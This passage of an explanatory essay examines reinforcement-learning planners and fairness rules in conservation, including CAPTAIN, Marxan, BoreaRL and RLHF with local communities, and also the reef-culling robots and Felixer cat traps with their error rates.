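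Dujardin and Chadès object that weighted sums favour extreme solutions. For example, if the options also include a mirror image of plan A, with otters at 0.3 and abalone at 0.9, both lopsided plans beat B under equal weights. Shifting weight towards either species only strengthens the plan that favours it, so no set of weights selects B, even though many people would consider it the obvious compromise.

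Max-min has the opposite fault. It would reject a plan that gave otters 1.0 and abalone 0.54 because abalone would do very slightly worse than under B. The Gini function avoids both extremes, but someone has to choose how steeply its weights fall.

The Gini function and unweighted max-min also treat the parties as interchangeable. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer call this *impartiality* and explicitly assume that all the objectives are equal. Applying that assumption to otters and abalone is a moral position, though it is easy to accept for two roads at a traffic light, another of their tests. A follower of Singer would first ask whether abalone feel anything.

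### Adding a fishery

People appear in the otter and abalone model only as poachers, as the source of oil spills, or as hunters who might help control otters. The reward does not include their own gains and losses. In California, the fishery for sea urchins, which otters also eat, is asking for more consideration. In April 2026 the California Sea Urchin Commission and the Pacific Legal Foundation (2026), a legal group that campaigns for property rights, petitioned the federal government to take the southern sea otter off the list of threatened species or write a special rule for it.

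Adding a fishery as a third party, and a plan C that suits it, changes the invented example. The Gini weights are now 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, each half the one before, as with two parties.

| Plan | Otters | Abalone | Fishery | Sum | Max-min | Gini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 1.6 | **0.5** | **0.52** |
| C | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | **1.8** | 0.3 | 0.47 |

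The sum now picks C, although C has the lowest total for the two species, 0.9 against 1.2 for A. Max-min still picks B.

The list of parties matters under every rule. If the designers counted divers and seafood processors separately and gave both the fishery's scores, the fishery would have twice the influence on the sum. The max-min result would not change, since a duplicate cannot lower the minimum, but a single new party with different interests can determine it. If that party scored 0.1 under B and did well under the other plans, max-min would select C instead of B.

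### The problem of scale

All three rules need otters and abalone on the same scale, and no natural one exists. In the 2007 version, abalone density levels ranged up to 1 per square metre, and the species counted as not at risk at 0.5 or above. Suppose plan A leaves 0.3 abalone per square metre and plan B leaves 0.55. Dividing by the top of the range gives 0.3 and 0.55, the scores in the first table. Dividing by the "not at risk" threshold gives 0.6 and 1.1.

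With only the two species counted, B now wins under the sum, by 1.65 to 1.5, and A wins under max-min, by 0.6 to 0.55. Both results have reversed, though nothing about the animals has changed. In a weighted sum, rescaling a species has the same effect as changing its weight, and designers expect to argue about weights. Max-min appears to need no weights, so people can easily overlook that the scales act as weights there too.

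Dujardin and Chadès use the model to set the scale. For each species, they compute the best and worst totals that management could produce, then divide by the difference. This makes the scale less arbitrary, but a species' score then depends on how much management could change its total. If the best possible management could raise abalone only from 0.1 to 0.2 per square metre, that small gain would count as much as raising otters from their worst level to their best.

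They then ask the manager to set a target level for each species. The software finds the feasible plan closest to those targets, measured mainly by the species that falls furthest short, and the manager can revise the targets after seeing the result. This makes the trade-off easier to see, but it doesn't settle who the manager should be.

### What trained agents did to the two species

*The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared the rules by training agents in the otter and abalone setting. The agent that maximised the sum scored 4 for otters and 87 for abalone, while the max-min agent scored 27 and 38. The max-min agent's total was much lower, 65 against 91, but the otters' score was almost seven times as high. Maximising the sum favoured the abalone at the otters' expense, the reverse of the invented example.

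In August 2026, Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, tried to correct an agent that had already learned to maximise the sum, without retraining it. The original agent rates the possible actions as before. A second neural network estimates how much each action would eventually add to the Gini score, given what each species has accumulated so far. The software combines the ratings and turns them into probabilities:

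probability of action a ∝ exp( base rating of a + λ × fairness rating of a )

At λ = 0 the agent behaves as it was trained, and a larger λ gives fairness more influence. The fair choice depends on the parties' running totals. If one party has accumulated 10 and the other 2, for example, the next unit should go to the party with 2.

They tested this with three learning algorithms, each with 20 random seeds. The uncorrected agents tended to build up the dominant species and neglect the weaker one. The corrected agents had the lowest inequality and the highest population for the worse-off species, better even than agents trained on the Gini function from the start. Their total reward stayed competitive.

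The correction worked much less well in another of their tests, in which an agent harvests four crops. With one algorithm, it raised the total from 700 to 804 but the worst-off crop only from 0.01 to 0.03. An agent trained on the Gini function raised that crop to 52, with a total of 483. One likely reason for the correction's small effect on the worst-off crop is that it adjusts the preferences an agent already has, so an action the agent almost never takes will usually stay rare. Inequality among the four crops still fell slightly with the correction, so an inequality figure can improve while one party gets almost nothing.

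These scores also add up populations over time, so a species that is abundant early and then disappears can score as well as one that survives throughout in moderate numbers. This is a serious weakness in the proxy target when the species is endangered.

Averaging over many runs can also hide an unequal outcome in a single run. In *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) trained agents on the Gini function that kept the two species more balanced than a weighted-sum method did, under three settings of the weights. They also proved that agents that choose partly at random can score at least as well on the Gini function as agents that do not, and sometimes better. In the invented example, a manager could toss a coin between plan A and its mirror image. Each species would then average 0.6, which beats plan B's 0.55 under both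 Gini and max-min. But there is only one coast, so one species would end up at 0.3 whichever way the coin fell. The paper's agents randomise one action at a time, which should balance the species more than a single toss would, but a score based on averages does not distinguish the two cases.

### A forest where one goal is harder to learn

A party can also lose because its interest is hard to learn, even when the designers weight it fairly. *BoreaRL* (Dsouza, Ofosu and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulator of northern forests in which an agent manages a stand of trees for 50 years. Each year the agent can thin or plant up to 100 stems per hectare and set a target share of conifers. Its two goals, storing carbon and keeping the underlying permafrost frozen, conflict because dense, dark conifers take up a lot of carbon but also absorb summer heat.

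The reward is a weighted sum of a carbon score and a permafrost score. The carbon score is the year's carbon gain in kilograms per square metre, divided by 2, with some bonuses and penalties. The permafrost score is the heat leaving the deep soil minus 2.5 times the heat entering it, in megajoules per square metre, divided by 40. The simulator limits both scores to between −1 and 1. Within those limits, and leaving out the bonuses and penalties, equal weights mean that one extra kilogram of carbon per square metre offsets 8 megajoules of heat entering the same area of deep soil. This ratio depends on the 2, the 40 and the 2.5 as well as the weights, so equal weights are not neutral. Dsouza and colleagues chose the 2.5 as a precaution because thawed permafrost often cannot be restored.

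Agents rewarded only for storing carbon learned quickly and increased the forest to about 1,280 stems per hectare. Agents rewarded only for protecting permafrost barely improved. Tree growth gives a clear signal within the year, while the effect on frozen soil is delayed and noisy. When a standard algorithm trained an agent on both goals, the steady carbon signal overwhelmed the permafrost signal, and the agent moved towards dense conifers.

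That algorithm averaged 4.7 on the combined score, hardly better than the 4.3 from a simple rule of keeping 1,000 stems per hectare. The best method, which averaged 8.5, let the agent skip some sites during training, including ones where the two goals pulled learning in conflicting directions. The agent learned to keep moderate densities and a mixture of species. So how well the permafrost did depended on the training method as well as the weight given to permafrost.

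Dsouza and colleagues describe BoreaRL as a tool for experiments and say that using it on real forests would require calibration against field data and expert review. They list biodiversity as a goal to add later, so the reward currently leaves out the forest's animals, as the Nile objectives left out fish.

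## CAPTAIN: an AI planner for protected areas

BoreaRL's agent manages one stand of trees. Governments face an earlier choice about which places to protect, and nearly 200 countries have agreed to protect 30 percent of the world's land and sea by 2030. *Improving biodiversity protection through artificial intelligence* (Silvestro, Goria and colleagues, 2022) introduced CAPTAIN (Conservation Area Prioritization Through Artificial INtelligence), a planner that uses reinforcement learning to pick areas to protect on a limited budget. Its designers tried rewarding it for saving species, for saving commercially valuable species and for protecting as much area as possible.

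### How CAPTAIN chooses land

In *We built an AI tool to help set priorities for conservation*, Silvestro (2024) compares CAPTAIN's training to a video game. The player places protected areas in an artificial world and gets a reward at the end of the game for each species that has survived.

The simulated world is a grid of cells containing individual organisms of many species. Individuals die, others replace them, and species spread to nearby cells. Human disturbance, such as logging or trawling, grows over time. It raises death rates, more for some species than for others, and lowers the number of organisms a cell can support. Climate change kills organisms that cannot tolerate the new conditions. One simulation can hold thousands of species and millions of individuals.

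The agent sees only a summary of this world. For each *protection unit*, a block of cells that it must protect as a whole, the summary includes:

- how many species live there that no protected unit already covers
- how many rare species live there
- what the unit costs relative to the remaining budget.

It does not include how sensitive each species is to disturbance, because nobody could run the necessary experiments on so many species. An agent that gets repeated surveys can infer some of this sensitivity from which species decline. The researchers fix the survey schedule in advance.

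The cost of protecting a unit is the sum of its cells' costs, and the agent normally adds one unit per time step until the money runs out. Disturbance inside the unit then drops to a low level and stays there, while climate change continues as before.

CAPTAIN chooses a unit with a small neural network, which turns each unit's summary into a score and then converts the scores into probabilities. The conversion uses the same kind of exponential formula as the fairness correction for otters and abalone. During training, CAPTAIN draws a unit at random with these probabilities, so it tries a range of choices. After training, it picks the unit with the highest probability.

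The reward is the total value of the species that have not gone extinct. If every species has the same value, the agent does best by preventing as many extinctions as possible. If the values are timber prices, it does best by saving the tree species with the most expensive timber. The designers can also replace this reward with the number of protected cells, regardless of which species live in them.

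CAPTAIN learns by a method called *evolution strategies*. The software makes many copies of the network with small random changes, plays a whole game with each copy, and shifts the network towards the copies that scored well. The method is simple and runs easily on many processors at once, but because it scores only whole games, it doesn't show which choices in a game affected the score.

### Rewarding species and rewarding area

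Silvestro and colleagues ran 250 simulations for each policy, varying the species, the climate and the pattern of disturbance. They compared each policy with protecting units at random on the same budget.

| What the reward counted | Surveys | Average result, compared with random protection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Species | Full, at every step | 26% more species protected |
| Species | Citizen science, at every step | 24.9% more species protected |
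| Species | Full, at the start only | 20% more species protected |
| Commercial value | Full, at every step | 10.9% fewer species lost |
| Protected area | Full, at every step | 13.6% more species lost |

The study reports some of these results as species protected and others as species lost, so the percentages may not all have the same base, but the ranking is clear enough. Citizen science, simulated as records of which species are present, with volunteers' typical errors and no counts of individuals, did almost as well as a repeated full census and better than a single error-free census. Both policies with repeated surveys beat random protection in 97.2 percent of simulations, compared with 91.2 percent for the single census.

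The agent rewarded for maximising protected area protected 27.6 percent more cells than the random policy, but on average more species died out. Its species losses varied so much between simulations that they did not differ significantly from those under the random policy, and the same was true of the agent rewarded for commercial value. The results therefore do not show that maximising area either harmed or helped the species.

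The agent got the extra area by buying the cheapest cells. In CAPTAIN, a cell's cost typically rises with human disturbance, so cheap cells tend to have little disturbance, and protecting them changes the least. Real governments face a similar temptation. Silvestro and colleagues warn that area targets could encourage "residual" reserves, on land and sea that extractive industries have no use for.

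An invented example shows a further problem. A planner has a budget of 6 and can choose among six units.

| Unit | Cost | Species living there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 | a, b, c, d, e |
| B | 3 | a, b, c, d |
| C | 3 | f, g, h |
| D, E and F | 2 each | a, b |

Buying D, E and F protects the most area but only two species. Buying A and B, the two richest units, protects five. Buying A and C protects all eight, because C has species that A lacks. Planners call this *complementarity*, and it is why the agent's summary counts only species that no protected unit already covers. In one simulation the researchers examined closely, the agent chose ten of 100 units. Some were only moderately rich in species, but together the ten contained more species than any of 10,000 random selections.

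The number of species inside reserves is still a proxy for the number that survive. In that simulation, 447 species lived in protected units at some point, but only 421 survived, because the reserves could not protect species from climate change. The species that died out mostly had small ranges, small populations and little resilience.

Area remains the main target in international agreements because governments can measure and compare it. At the UN biodiversity summit in Armenia in October 2026, more than 80 conservation, Indigenous and civil society groups asked governments to keep mining, oil and gas out of protected areas. In their letter, quoted in Mongabay's *COP17* (2026), they wrote that "meeting a numerical target will mean little" if industry can still operate there. The simulations leave out this problem because they assume that protection always works.

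### The comparison with Marxan

Marxan is the most widely used software for planning reserves. Its user sets a target, such as protecting a tenth of every species' range, and Marxan looks for the cheapest set of sites that meets it. It uses *simulated annealing*, a method that adds and drops sites at random, keeps changes that improve the plan, and sometimes accepts a worse plan to avoid getting stuck. It accepts worse plans less often as the search goes on. Users can also add a penalty for scattered reserves, which favours large connected ones.

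Marxan therefore searches for the lowest-cost way to reach a given level of protection, while CAPTAIN searches for the way to save the most species on a given budget. Marxan also works from one snapshot of the data, so it does not plan for later changes, though planners can update the data and run it again.

Silvestro and colleagues gave Marxan a fixed budget so that it could be compared with CAPTAIN. When both programs spent the whole budget in one step, CAPTAIN lost fewer species in 64 percent of the 250 simulations, with an average improvement of 9.2 percent. When both added one unit at a time and CAPTAIN received full surveys at every step, it did better than Marxan in 77.2 percent of the simulations and reduced species loss by an average of 18.5 percent.

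The single-step result is the better test of the planning method, because CAPTAIN could not benefit from adjusting its plan as conditions changed. CAPTAIN still had an advantage over Marxan, since it had trained in the same kind of simulated world as the test and on the same measure of success, while Marxan's method was built for another purpose.

The researchers then tested CAPTAIN on real data from Madagascar. The data covered 1,517 tree species that grow nowhere else, on a map of 22,394 units, each 5 by 5 kilometres. The budget covered at most a tenth of the units, and the target was to protect at least a tenth of every species' range.

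The map showed where each species could live according to models of its range, and some of those places had lost their forest. To allow for this, the researchers gave each species a random sensitivity d between 0 and 1. They kept the species in a unit with probability

1 − d × D

where D is the level of human disturbance in the unit, also from 0 to 1. For example, a species with a sensitivity of 0.8 had a 60 percent chance of being present where disturbance was 0.5. They made 50 versions of the map this way and ran both programs on each.

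CAPTAIN met the target for every species in 68 percent of the versions. Marxan did so in at most 2 percent, with or without the penalty for scattered reserves. CAPTAIN's plans protected a median of 22 percent of each species' range, against 14 percent for Marxan's. The medians are the fairer comparison, because a plan that fell short for just one of the 1,517 tree species failed the first measure, as did a plan that fell short for hundreds.

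CAPTAIN planned for a real island after training only on simulated landscapes, which is impressive. But the test did not model change over time, so it did not use CAPTAIN's main advantage over Marxan. It also measured how much of each species' range lay inside the reserves, not how many trees would survive. Silvestro makes the modest claim that the experiment shows the technology can be used with real data. His example of a priority area is the Sava region, where Marojejy National Park has long existed.

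### The map that Madagascar adopted

In late March 2026, 70 people met in Madagascar to draw up the country's first full set of scientific priorities for protecting land since 1995. According to Campaign for Nature's *70 Experts Redraw Madagascar’s Terrestrial Conservation Map for the First Time* (2026), 50 of them were scientists, and the group covered seven groups of species, including plants, lemurs, freshwater fish and arthropods (insects, spiders and their relatives). Their map marks about 18 million hectares, roughly a third of the country.

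The organisers gave most weight to places that at least three expert groups had marked independently. These include about 2.7 million hectares for new protected areas and 3.3 million for extending existing ones. Areas totalling 12.7 million hectares, which partly overlap with the others, need surveys first because too little is known about what lives there.

AI planning does not appear to have played a part in this. Campaign for Nature mentions no AI, and neither it nor Mongabay's *New survey methods uncover new insights into Madagascar's biodiversity* (2026) mentions CAPTAIN. Mongabay does describe computer modelling before what seems to be the same workshop. Entomologists used survey data to estimate how quickly insect species change with distance. Up to two-thirds of the species at one site will be missing from another 80 kilometres away, so the entomologists gave priority to forest far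 from existing reserves and mapped the top 50 sites.

Their findings also raise a concern about the CAPTAIN test. Brian Fisher, who led the insect work, told Mongabay that reserves designed around bird or lemur hotspots will consistently fail to represent insects and fungi, because different forces determine where they live. A plan that covers every endemic tree may have the same weakness. *Identifying valuable forest habitats for conservation in north-western Germany* (Horn, Silvestro and colleagues, 2026) used CAPTAIN to pick the best 30 percent of forest sites in one German state, based on the habitats of just ten bird species. The plan protected the most endangered birds about equally well when it also took into account the income landowners would give up. The study does not show whether beetles would fare as well.

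The workshop's method is also biased, because a place marked only by the insect experts would not meet the three-group requirement, even if its insects lived nowhere else. If CAPTAIN's data included those species, it would detect that no other reserve covered them.

Madagascar's government also supports the workshop's map and intends to fast-track protection of the highest-confidence areas over the next two years. CAPTAIN's plans for Madagascar, by contrast, were a research exercise.

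### Planning for bad outcomes

A planner that does well on average can still do badly in some futures. Suppose one plan saves 100 species on average but only 40 in the worst quarter of cases, while another averages 90 and saves 80 in the worst quarter. A government might reasonably prefer the second plan because extinction is irreversible, but CAPTAIN, as originally trained, would choose the first.

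In November 2026, Quintero Ossa, Silvestro and colleagues tried to give CAPTAIN this kind of caution in *Beyond Expected Value*. They used data on 583 marine species around New Zealand and a budget of 17,000 cells. They trained one version of the agent to learn the whole spread of possible results, and a variant of it on only the worst quarter of its games. They also varied how many cells the agent protected at each step. The table gives the number of species the model projects in each extinction-risk category.

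| Training | Cells per step | Near threatened | Vulnerable | Endangered | Critically endangered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No protection | – | 86 | 30 | 12 | 60 |
| Original method | 1,000 | 24 | 18 | 4 | 5 |
| Original method | 50 | 27 | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Spread of results, all games | 50 | 28 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Spread of results, worst quarter | 50 | 20 | 8 | 2 | 5 |

Quintero Ossa and colleagues conclude that training on the worst quarter did not help on any measure, but their counts are mixed. The worst-quarter version left fewer near-threatened and vulnerable species than the comparison version, though it left two endangered species and the comparison left none. Each result comes from a single training run, and the worst-quarter version trained on twice as many games per update, so differences this small could be chance.

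The experiment could hardly have shown a benefit from caution anyway, because caution can only help if some of the simulated futures are disastrous. The disturbance was mild and there was only one climate scenario, so the worst quarter of futures looked like the average. When the researchers tested each finished agent against ten different patterns of disturbance, the agent produced exactly the same counts all ten times.

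Most of the ecological gain came from taking smaller steps, which let the agent reassess more often. When it protected 50 cells at a time instead of 1,000, no species remained endangered, even with the original training method. A newer method that assigns credit to individual decisions gave slightly worse results but needed about 19 hours of computing instead of 58.

### A simple rule that beat a trained agent

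The Lake Malawi basin provides a stronger reason to check whether learning is needed. The lake has more than 1,000 species of cichlid fish found nowhere else. Yao (2026), in *RL-Driven Sustainable Land-Use Allocation for the Lake Malawi Basin*, trained an agent to rearrange land use in a 25-kilometre square on its western shore. Its reward started from the estimated value of each kind of land to people, in dollars per hectare per year:

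- crops, 332
- buildings, 295
- trees, 238
- rangeland, 184
- bare ground, 0.

The figure for crops includes a 35 percent increase for regenerative farming. Without it, buildings would be worth more than crops. Yao added bonuses for keeping forest, crops and buildings in connected blocks and for planting trees by the water, and a penalty for placing crops or buildings there.

With the dollar values alone, the agent spread buildings across the landscape. With the extra terms, it expanded cropland and moved some crops and buildings away from the shore. None of the terms includes fish. The simulation also has a safeguard that ends a run if the land's release of water vapour falls too far, but Yao set the permitted fall at 100 percent, so it could never take effect.

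The trained agent raised the total score by 8.50 on average, while random changes lowered it by 4.82. But a *greedy* rule, which simulates every permitted change and makes the one with the largest immediate gain, raised the score by 12.95. The greedy rule beat the trained agent on all 24 test grids.

Yao suggests that the agent did poorly partly because it had no information about where the water was, although its penalty depended on that. The task also suits a greedy rule, because land in this model changes only when the agent changes it, so looking ahead helps less. In CAPTAIN's simulations, species move and threats grow, and a planner that looks ahead should do better. Silvestro and colleagues compared CAPTAIN with random choice, with picking the richest units and with Marxan. A greedy rule that recalculated after each purchase would be a stronger baseline, and the Lake Malawi result makes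 it the most important missing comparison.

### Land that people already use

All of these programs treat land as units with costs, but some of those units are people's homes, farms or hunting grounds. In *Reconciling top-down and bottom-up conservation priorities with reinforcement learning from human feedback*, Silvestro, Goria and colleagues acknowledge that colonial authorities created some early protected areas by forcing out local communities, and that priorities such as elite sport hunting had little to do with biology. The displaced people became known as "conservation refugees". Their displacement was unjust, and many communities still resent conservation because of it, which makes reserves hard to sustain.

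*Conservation needs to break free from global priority mapping* (Wyborn and Evans, 2021) argues that maps can continue this history without anyone intending it. Wyborn and Evans found more than 150 papers since 2000 that mapped conservation priorities for the whole world. Mapmakers have to standardise data to combine it at that scale, and they lose whatever does not fit in a data layer, including much Indigenous and local knowledge. The maps reflect their makers' views about which places and species matter, even though they look neutral. Wyborn and Evans also doubt that the maps are much use, since few national biodiversity or climate strategies include them.

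Their criticism was aimed at global maps, while CAPTAIN's published tests cover single countries or regions, but the Madagascar test has the same weakness in its cost figures. It set the cost of protecting a unit in proportion to human disturbance, which is not the same as what residents would lose. On this measure, a cleared and settled area has a high cost, while a forest where people hunt and gather without leaving much trace has a low cost. A planner that favors low-cost areas would tend to select the forest, even if its residents depended on it completely.

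Wyborn and Evans drew two replies. *Conservation needs to integrate knowledge across scales* agrees that effective and fair conservation must be rooted locally, but calls the choice between local and global knowledge a false one. Its signatories include Bernardo Strassburg and Piero Visconti, who have both made global priority maps. Silvestro and colleagues add that purely local projects have limits too. They may lack the money to resist logging or mining, duplicate one another, or concentrate on places that are easy to reach. People in a single village also can't see that they have the last unprotected population of a species.

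This is a good defence of large-scale maps, but it doesn't address the complaint about who makes them. Araújo (2025), in *Conflicting rationalities limit the uptake of spatial conservation prioritizations*, reports that only 6 percent of 2,456 planning studies considered social dimensions. He thinks this is one reason so few governments use such plans, since a finished map can look like scientists taking over a political decision. He would have residents, landowners and officials help set the goals at the start, then use software to compare several plans.

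### Adding local people's feedback to the reward

Silvestro and colleagues propose to bring residents into CAPTAIN through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a method that developers also use to make language models follow people's preferences. The agent first makes a plan from biological and cost data. Residents respond to it, the software turns their responses into a second reward, and the agent plans again:

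total reward = R<sub>biological and cost</sub> + α × R<sub>human</sub>

The number α, which is zero or more, sets how much local preferences count. At zero, the feedback changes nothing. Researchers can run the planner with different values to see how much protection species lose for each increase in local satisfaction.

Residents could give feedback in three ways.

*Choosing between two plans.* The Bradley-Terry model is a standard statistical method for finding the scores that best explain people's choices. If two plans have scores r<sub>1</sub> and r<sub>2</sub>, the chance that someone prefers the first is exp(r<sub>1</sub>) / [exp(r<sub>1</sub>) + exp(r<sub>2</sub>)]. If the first plan scores 1 point higher, that chance is about 73 percent.

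People mark places on a map, such as sacred sites or traditional hunting grounds. The software spreads each mark over the surrounding area, creating a zone where protection earns a bonus or a penalty.

Residents speak or write their answers to a survey, and a language model converts the answers into a list of numbers that represents their preferences. This method requires the least effort from residents but is the hardest for them to check, because nobody can tell from the numbers whether the model interpreted the answers correctly.

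People's answers will also depend on what they are offered. The benefits of saving a species are spread across the world, while most of the losses fall on the people nearby. A village might reject a hunting ban but accept it if it came with a share of tourism income or firmer rights to its land. Planners would therefore need to decide what compensation to offer before they ask.

Communities also disagree among themselves. If the software pooled all the responses, the people most vocal or most comfortable with technology would dominate, a problem known as *elite capture*. One remedy is to give each group an equity weight, with larger weights for vulnerable or displaced groups. Silvestro and colleagues consider this inadequate because a weighted average can still produce a compromise that satisfies nobody. They prefer to apply the max-min rule from the otter and abalone tests to groups of people,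 so that the agent looks for the plan that makes the least satisfied group as satisfied as possible.

Silvestro and colleagues' objection to averages also applies to max-min, which tends to favour plans that every group can just about tolerate. They also give a better reason for using max-min, which is that it prevents the planner from sacrificing a minority's livelihood to please a larger group. As with the fishery, though, the result depends on the list of parties. If the organisers count herders and farmers as one group, a plan that ruins the herders can still look acceptable. Silvestro and colleagues recognise that there may be no plan that suits everyone, and suggest giving communities several acceptable plans to discuss.

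The proposal has not been tested in the field. Language models would first play local officials and community representatives, to find out which kinds of feedback the software can handle and how much it needs. According to the proposal, this step can only calibrate the software, partly because the models' training data contain so little Indigenous knowledge. Workshops and surveys with real communities would follow. A related method, *VORTEX* (2025), uses a language model to adjust rewards to human preferences. Its conservation test is also a simulation, of ranger patrols in a park with 400 areas. The basic reward in that test is 0.9 for a secure area and 0.1 for one at risk, regardless of how many animals the area has.

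CAPTAIN's formula also treats people and species differently. Max-min protects the worst-off group of people, but species are in the other term, where gains for some can offset the loss of another. If α is large, the plan could leave a frog unprotected because it lives only where a group wants to farm. A community's refusal to move counts as a low score, which protecting enough species elsewhere can outweigh if α is small. Silvestro and colleagues want the method to uphold Indigenous sovereignty, but no value of α gives a community the right to refuse. That right would have to be a constraint on the planner, like the judge's minimum spill on the Columbia.

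## Machines that kill invasive animals

Cats and starfish can cross reserve boundaries, so conservation managers also kill animals inside the places they protect. In Australia, engineers have built machines to do some of this. COTSbot and the later RangerBot are underwater robots that find crown-of-thorns starfish on the Great Barrier Reef and kill them by injection. The Felixer is a box placed beside a track, where it sprays poison gel onto passing feral cats and foxes. These machines use software to pick out individual animals of the species people have chosen to target.

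### Robots on the reef

Crown-of-thorns starfish eat coral, and managers kill them because outbreaks do so much damage. The Australian Centre for Robotic Vision attributes about 40 percent of the Great Barrier Reef's total loss of coral cover to them. The starfish are a native species, not an invasive one, as the Great Barrier Reef Foundation's *Expanding our toolkit in the fight against crown-of-thorns starfish* points out.

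Roboticists at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) trained COTSbot's software on thousands of images with and without the starfish. According to QUT's *Eliminating invasive reef species*, the robot steers itself, analyses images on board and injects bile salts into each starfish it detects. Its developers reported a detection performance of "well over 99%", quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Poison-Injecting Robot Submarine Assassinates Sea Stars to Save Coral Reefs*.

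The New Daily (2015) reported that in the first reef trials an operator would have to confirm each starfish before the robot injected it. Once the robot had worked well under supervision, its developers let it inject without approval and monitored the results, according to Cosmos' *Robot delivers lethal injection to crown of thorns starfish*. QUT's *Robot reef protector sees a new way to check Great Barrier Reef health* (2018) described RangerBot, which people operate from a tablet, as ready for testing on the reef.

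Divers still do the official culling. The Reef Authority's *Crown-of-thorns Starfish Control Program* (2025) describes teams that have killed over 1.4 million starfish by hand since 2012, in more than 155,000 diver hours, or about nine an hour. The Reef Authority says the programme covered 220 reefs in 2025–26. Research described in Scimex's *The benefits of crown-of-thorns starfish control on the Great Barrier Reef* found that years of targeted control had protected coral. This finding supports the programme but doesn't show that the robots would have the same effect. The robots' 99 percent figure measures recognition, so a robot could achieve it and still miss starfish hidden under the coral.

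### How the Felixer recognises a cat

Older Felixers have four lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser beams. Rickards, Read and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Felixer cat control device safe for marsupial carnivores?*, describe the conditions for firing:

- the animal blocks two "activation" beams at once, at about the same distance
- it does not block the top beam, which would mean it is too tall
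- it blocks the bottom beam no longer than a walking cat's legs would
- its speed matches the average for a cat or fox.

The device then squirts a gel containing the poison 1080 onto the animal's flank, and the animal swallows it while grooming. Newer units add a camera and image-recognition software to the lidar.

People choose the site, the sensitivity setting and when to load the poison, but nobody approves each shot. The Australian guidance in *Feral cat management tool* requires at least two weeks in photo-only mode before users arm the device, and prohibits arming it if it wrongly identifies more than 0.5 percent of other animals as targets. Pets can wear Bluetooth tags that switch the device off.

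The machine also needs a lot of care. In *The bush turkey among the cats*, Reardon-Smith (2025) describes a rainforest ranger who levelled the ground with a shovel, fitted a larger solar panel and laid artificial grass to keep mud off the sensors. A national parks employee told her that "everyone wants the output, but no one wants to train the algorithm".

Unlike the reef robots, Felixers are in regular use. The Western Australian Feral Cat Working Group reports more than 180 deployed across Australia. The federal environment department's *War on feral cats* lists them among the methods used on Christmas Island, where managers have removed more than 1,100 cats since 2022.

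### What happened to the cats

*Effectiveness of the Felixer grooming trap for the control of feral cats* (Moseby, McGregor and Read, 2020) reports the clearest success, a six-week trial of 20 Felixers in a fenced 26-square-kilometre paddock in South Australia. The devices fired at 33 of the 43 cats that passed. The estimated cat population fell from 48 to 17, while cat activity in a neighbouring paddock without Felixers stayed stable. None of 1,024 passes by other animals, people and vehicles set off a device. Using Felixers at this density, about three for every four square kilometres, would be expensive over a large area.

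*Operational field trialling of Felixer™ grooming traps* (Pedler, Read and colleagues, 2024) reports a 30-month trial of up to nine devices in Sturt National Park, New South Wales. The devices fired at only 292 of 1,144 passing cats. Six of the nine firings at cats with tracking collars were fatal. Over the final year, cameras recorded 19 cats per 100 nights in the area with Felixers and 46 in an area without cat control. The Felixer area was partly fenced and the other was open, so the fence may explain some of the difference.

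Felixers cost about as much per cat as a professional shooter. They cost A$274 per cat in one month and A$597 in another, while two shooting campaigns cost A$299 and A$571 per cat. The Felixer figures count cats fired at, some of which survived, so they somewhat understate the cost per cat killed. Read founded the company that develops the Felixer, and Moseby holds shares in it. Pedler and colleagues disclosed this and kept both out of data collection.

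Results were weaker in open forest. *Felixer™ grooming trap trial, 2020–23* (Wayne, Chambers and colleagues, 2023) tested the trap in four areas of about 14,000 hectares each in Western Australia. Changes in cat detections ranged from a 49 percent fall to a 4 percent rise, and only one area showed a significant reduction against its reference site. New cats can move in very quickly. Page, in *Deploying AI in the war against feral cats*, summarises the same trials as a reduction of "up to 49%", the best of the four results. She reports that cat activity also fell in a larger trial with AI cameras in 2025 and 2026, but scientists are still analysing the data.

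The purpose of killing cats is to help native animals, but neither Moseby's nor Pedler's team reported whether native animals increased as a result. Cat deaths are a proxy for that benefit, and a good one inside a fence, where, as Reardon-Smith notes, bilbies and other native species recover once people remove every cat. She calls the benefits more ambiguous where control leaves many cats behind.

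### Rare errors and many harmless passes

At Sturt the devices misfired 11 times, at eight red kangaroos, a euro (another kind of kangaroo), a bilby and a tumbleweed. That is an error rate of only 0.07 percent, because there were about 16,277 harmless passes. But harmless passes outnumbered those by cats and foxes by 14 to one, so a slightly higher rate would have changed the picture. The share of firings that are mistakes is

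eN / (eN + hT)

where N is the number of harmless passes, e the error rate, T the number of passes by targets, and h the share of those that the device fires at. The Sturt devices fired at 293 targets, including one fox. The table keeps the harmless passes and the hit rate as they were and varies the rest.

| Error rate | Misfires | Mistakes as a share of all firings | Same share with 90% fewer cats and foxes |
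| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.07% (observed) | 11 | 4% | 27% |
| 0.5% (the limit in the guidance) | 81 | 22% | 74% |
| 1% | 163 | 36% | 85% |

A device that correctly identified 99 percent of passes by non-targets would therefore have fired more than a third of its shots at them. That share rises as the programme succeeds, because there are fewer cats to shoot but kangaroos still walk past.

An average error rate can hide a high rate for one species. Mice and vehicles made up much of the traffic at Sturt, and neither produces lidar readings much like a cat's. Rickards and colleagues tested unarmed Felixers in Tasmania, which classed endangered Tasmanian devils as targets in 23.1 percent of 528 passes. The devices misclassified spotted-tailed quolls, which are closer to a cat's weight, in only one of 507 passes. If devils accounted for 100 of 10,000 harmless passes at a site, a Felixer would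 wrongly target about 23 of them. With no other errors, its overall rate would be 0.23 percent, well within the 0.5 percent limit, so managers need to check the rate for each vulnerable species.

Whether a misfire kills depends on the dose. Many native animals tolerate 1080, which occurs naturally in some Australian plants. Pedler and colleagues calculate that a 25-kilogram kangaroo would have to swallow ten cartridges to reach the dose that kills half of kangaroos that size, and they think the misfires at Sturt probably did no harm. For a young devil of 2.5 kilograms, figures from Rickards and colleagues imply that this dose is about 1.3 cartridges, so a second visit could be fatal. Smaller doses can still cause seizures and retching, and leave a devil unable to defend itself.

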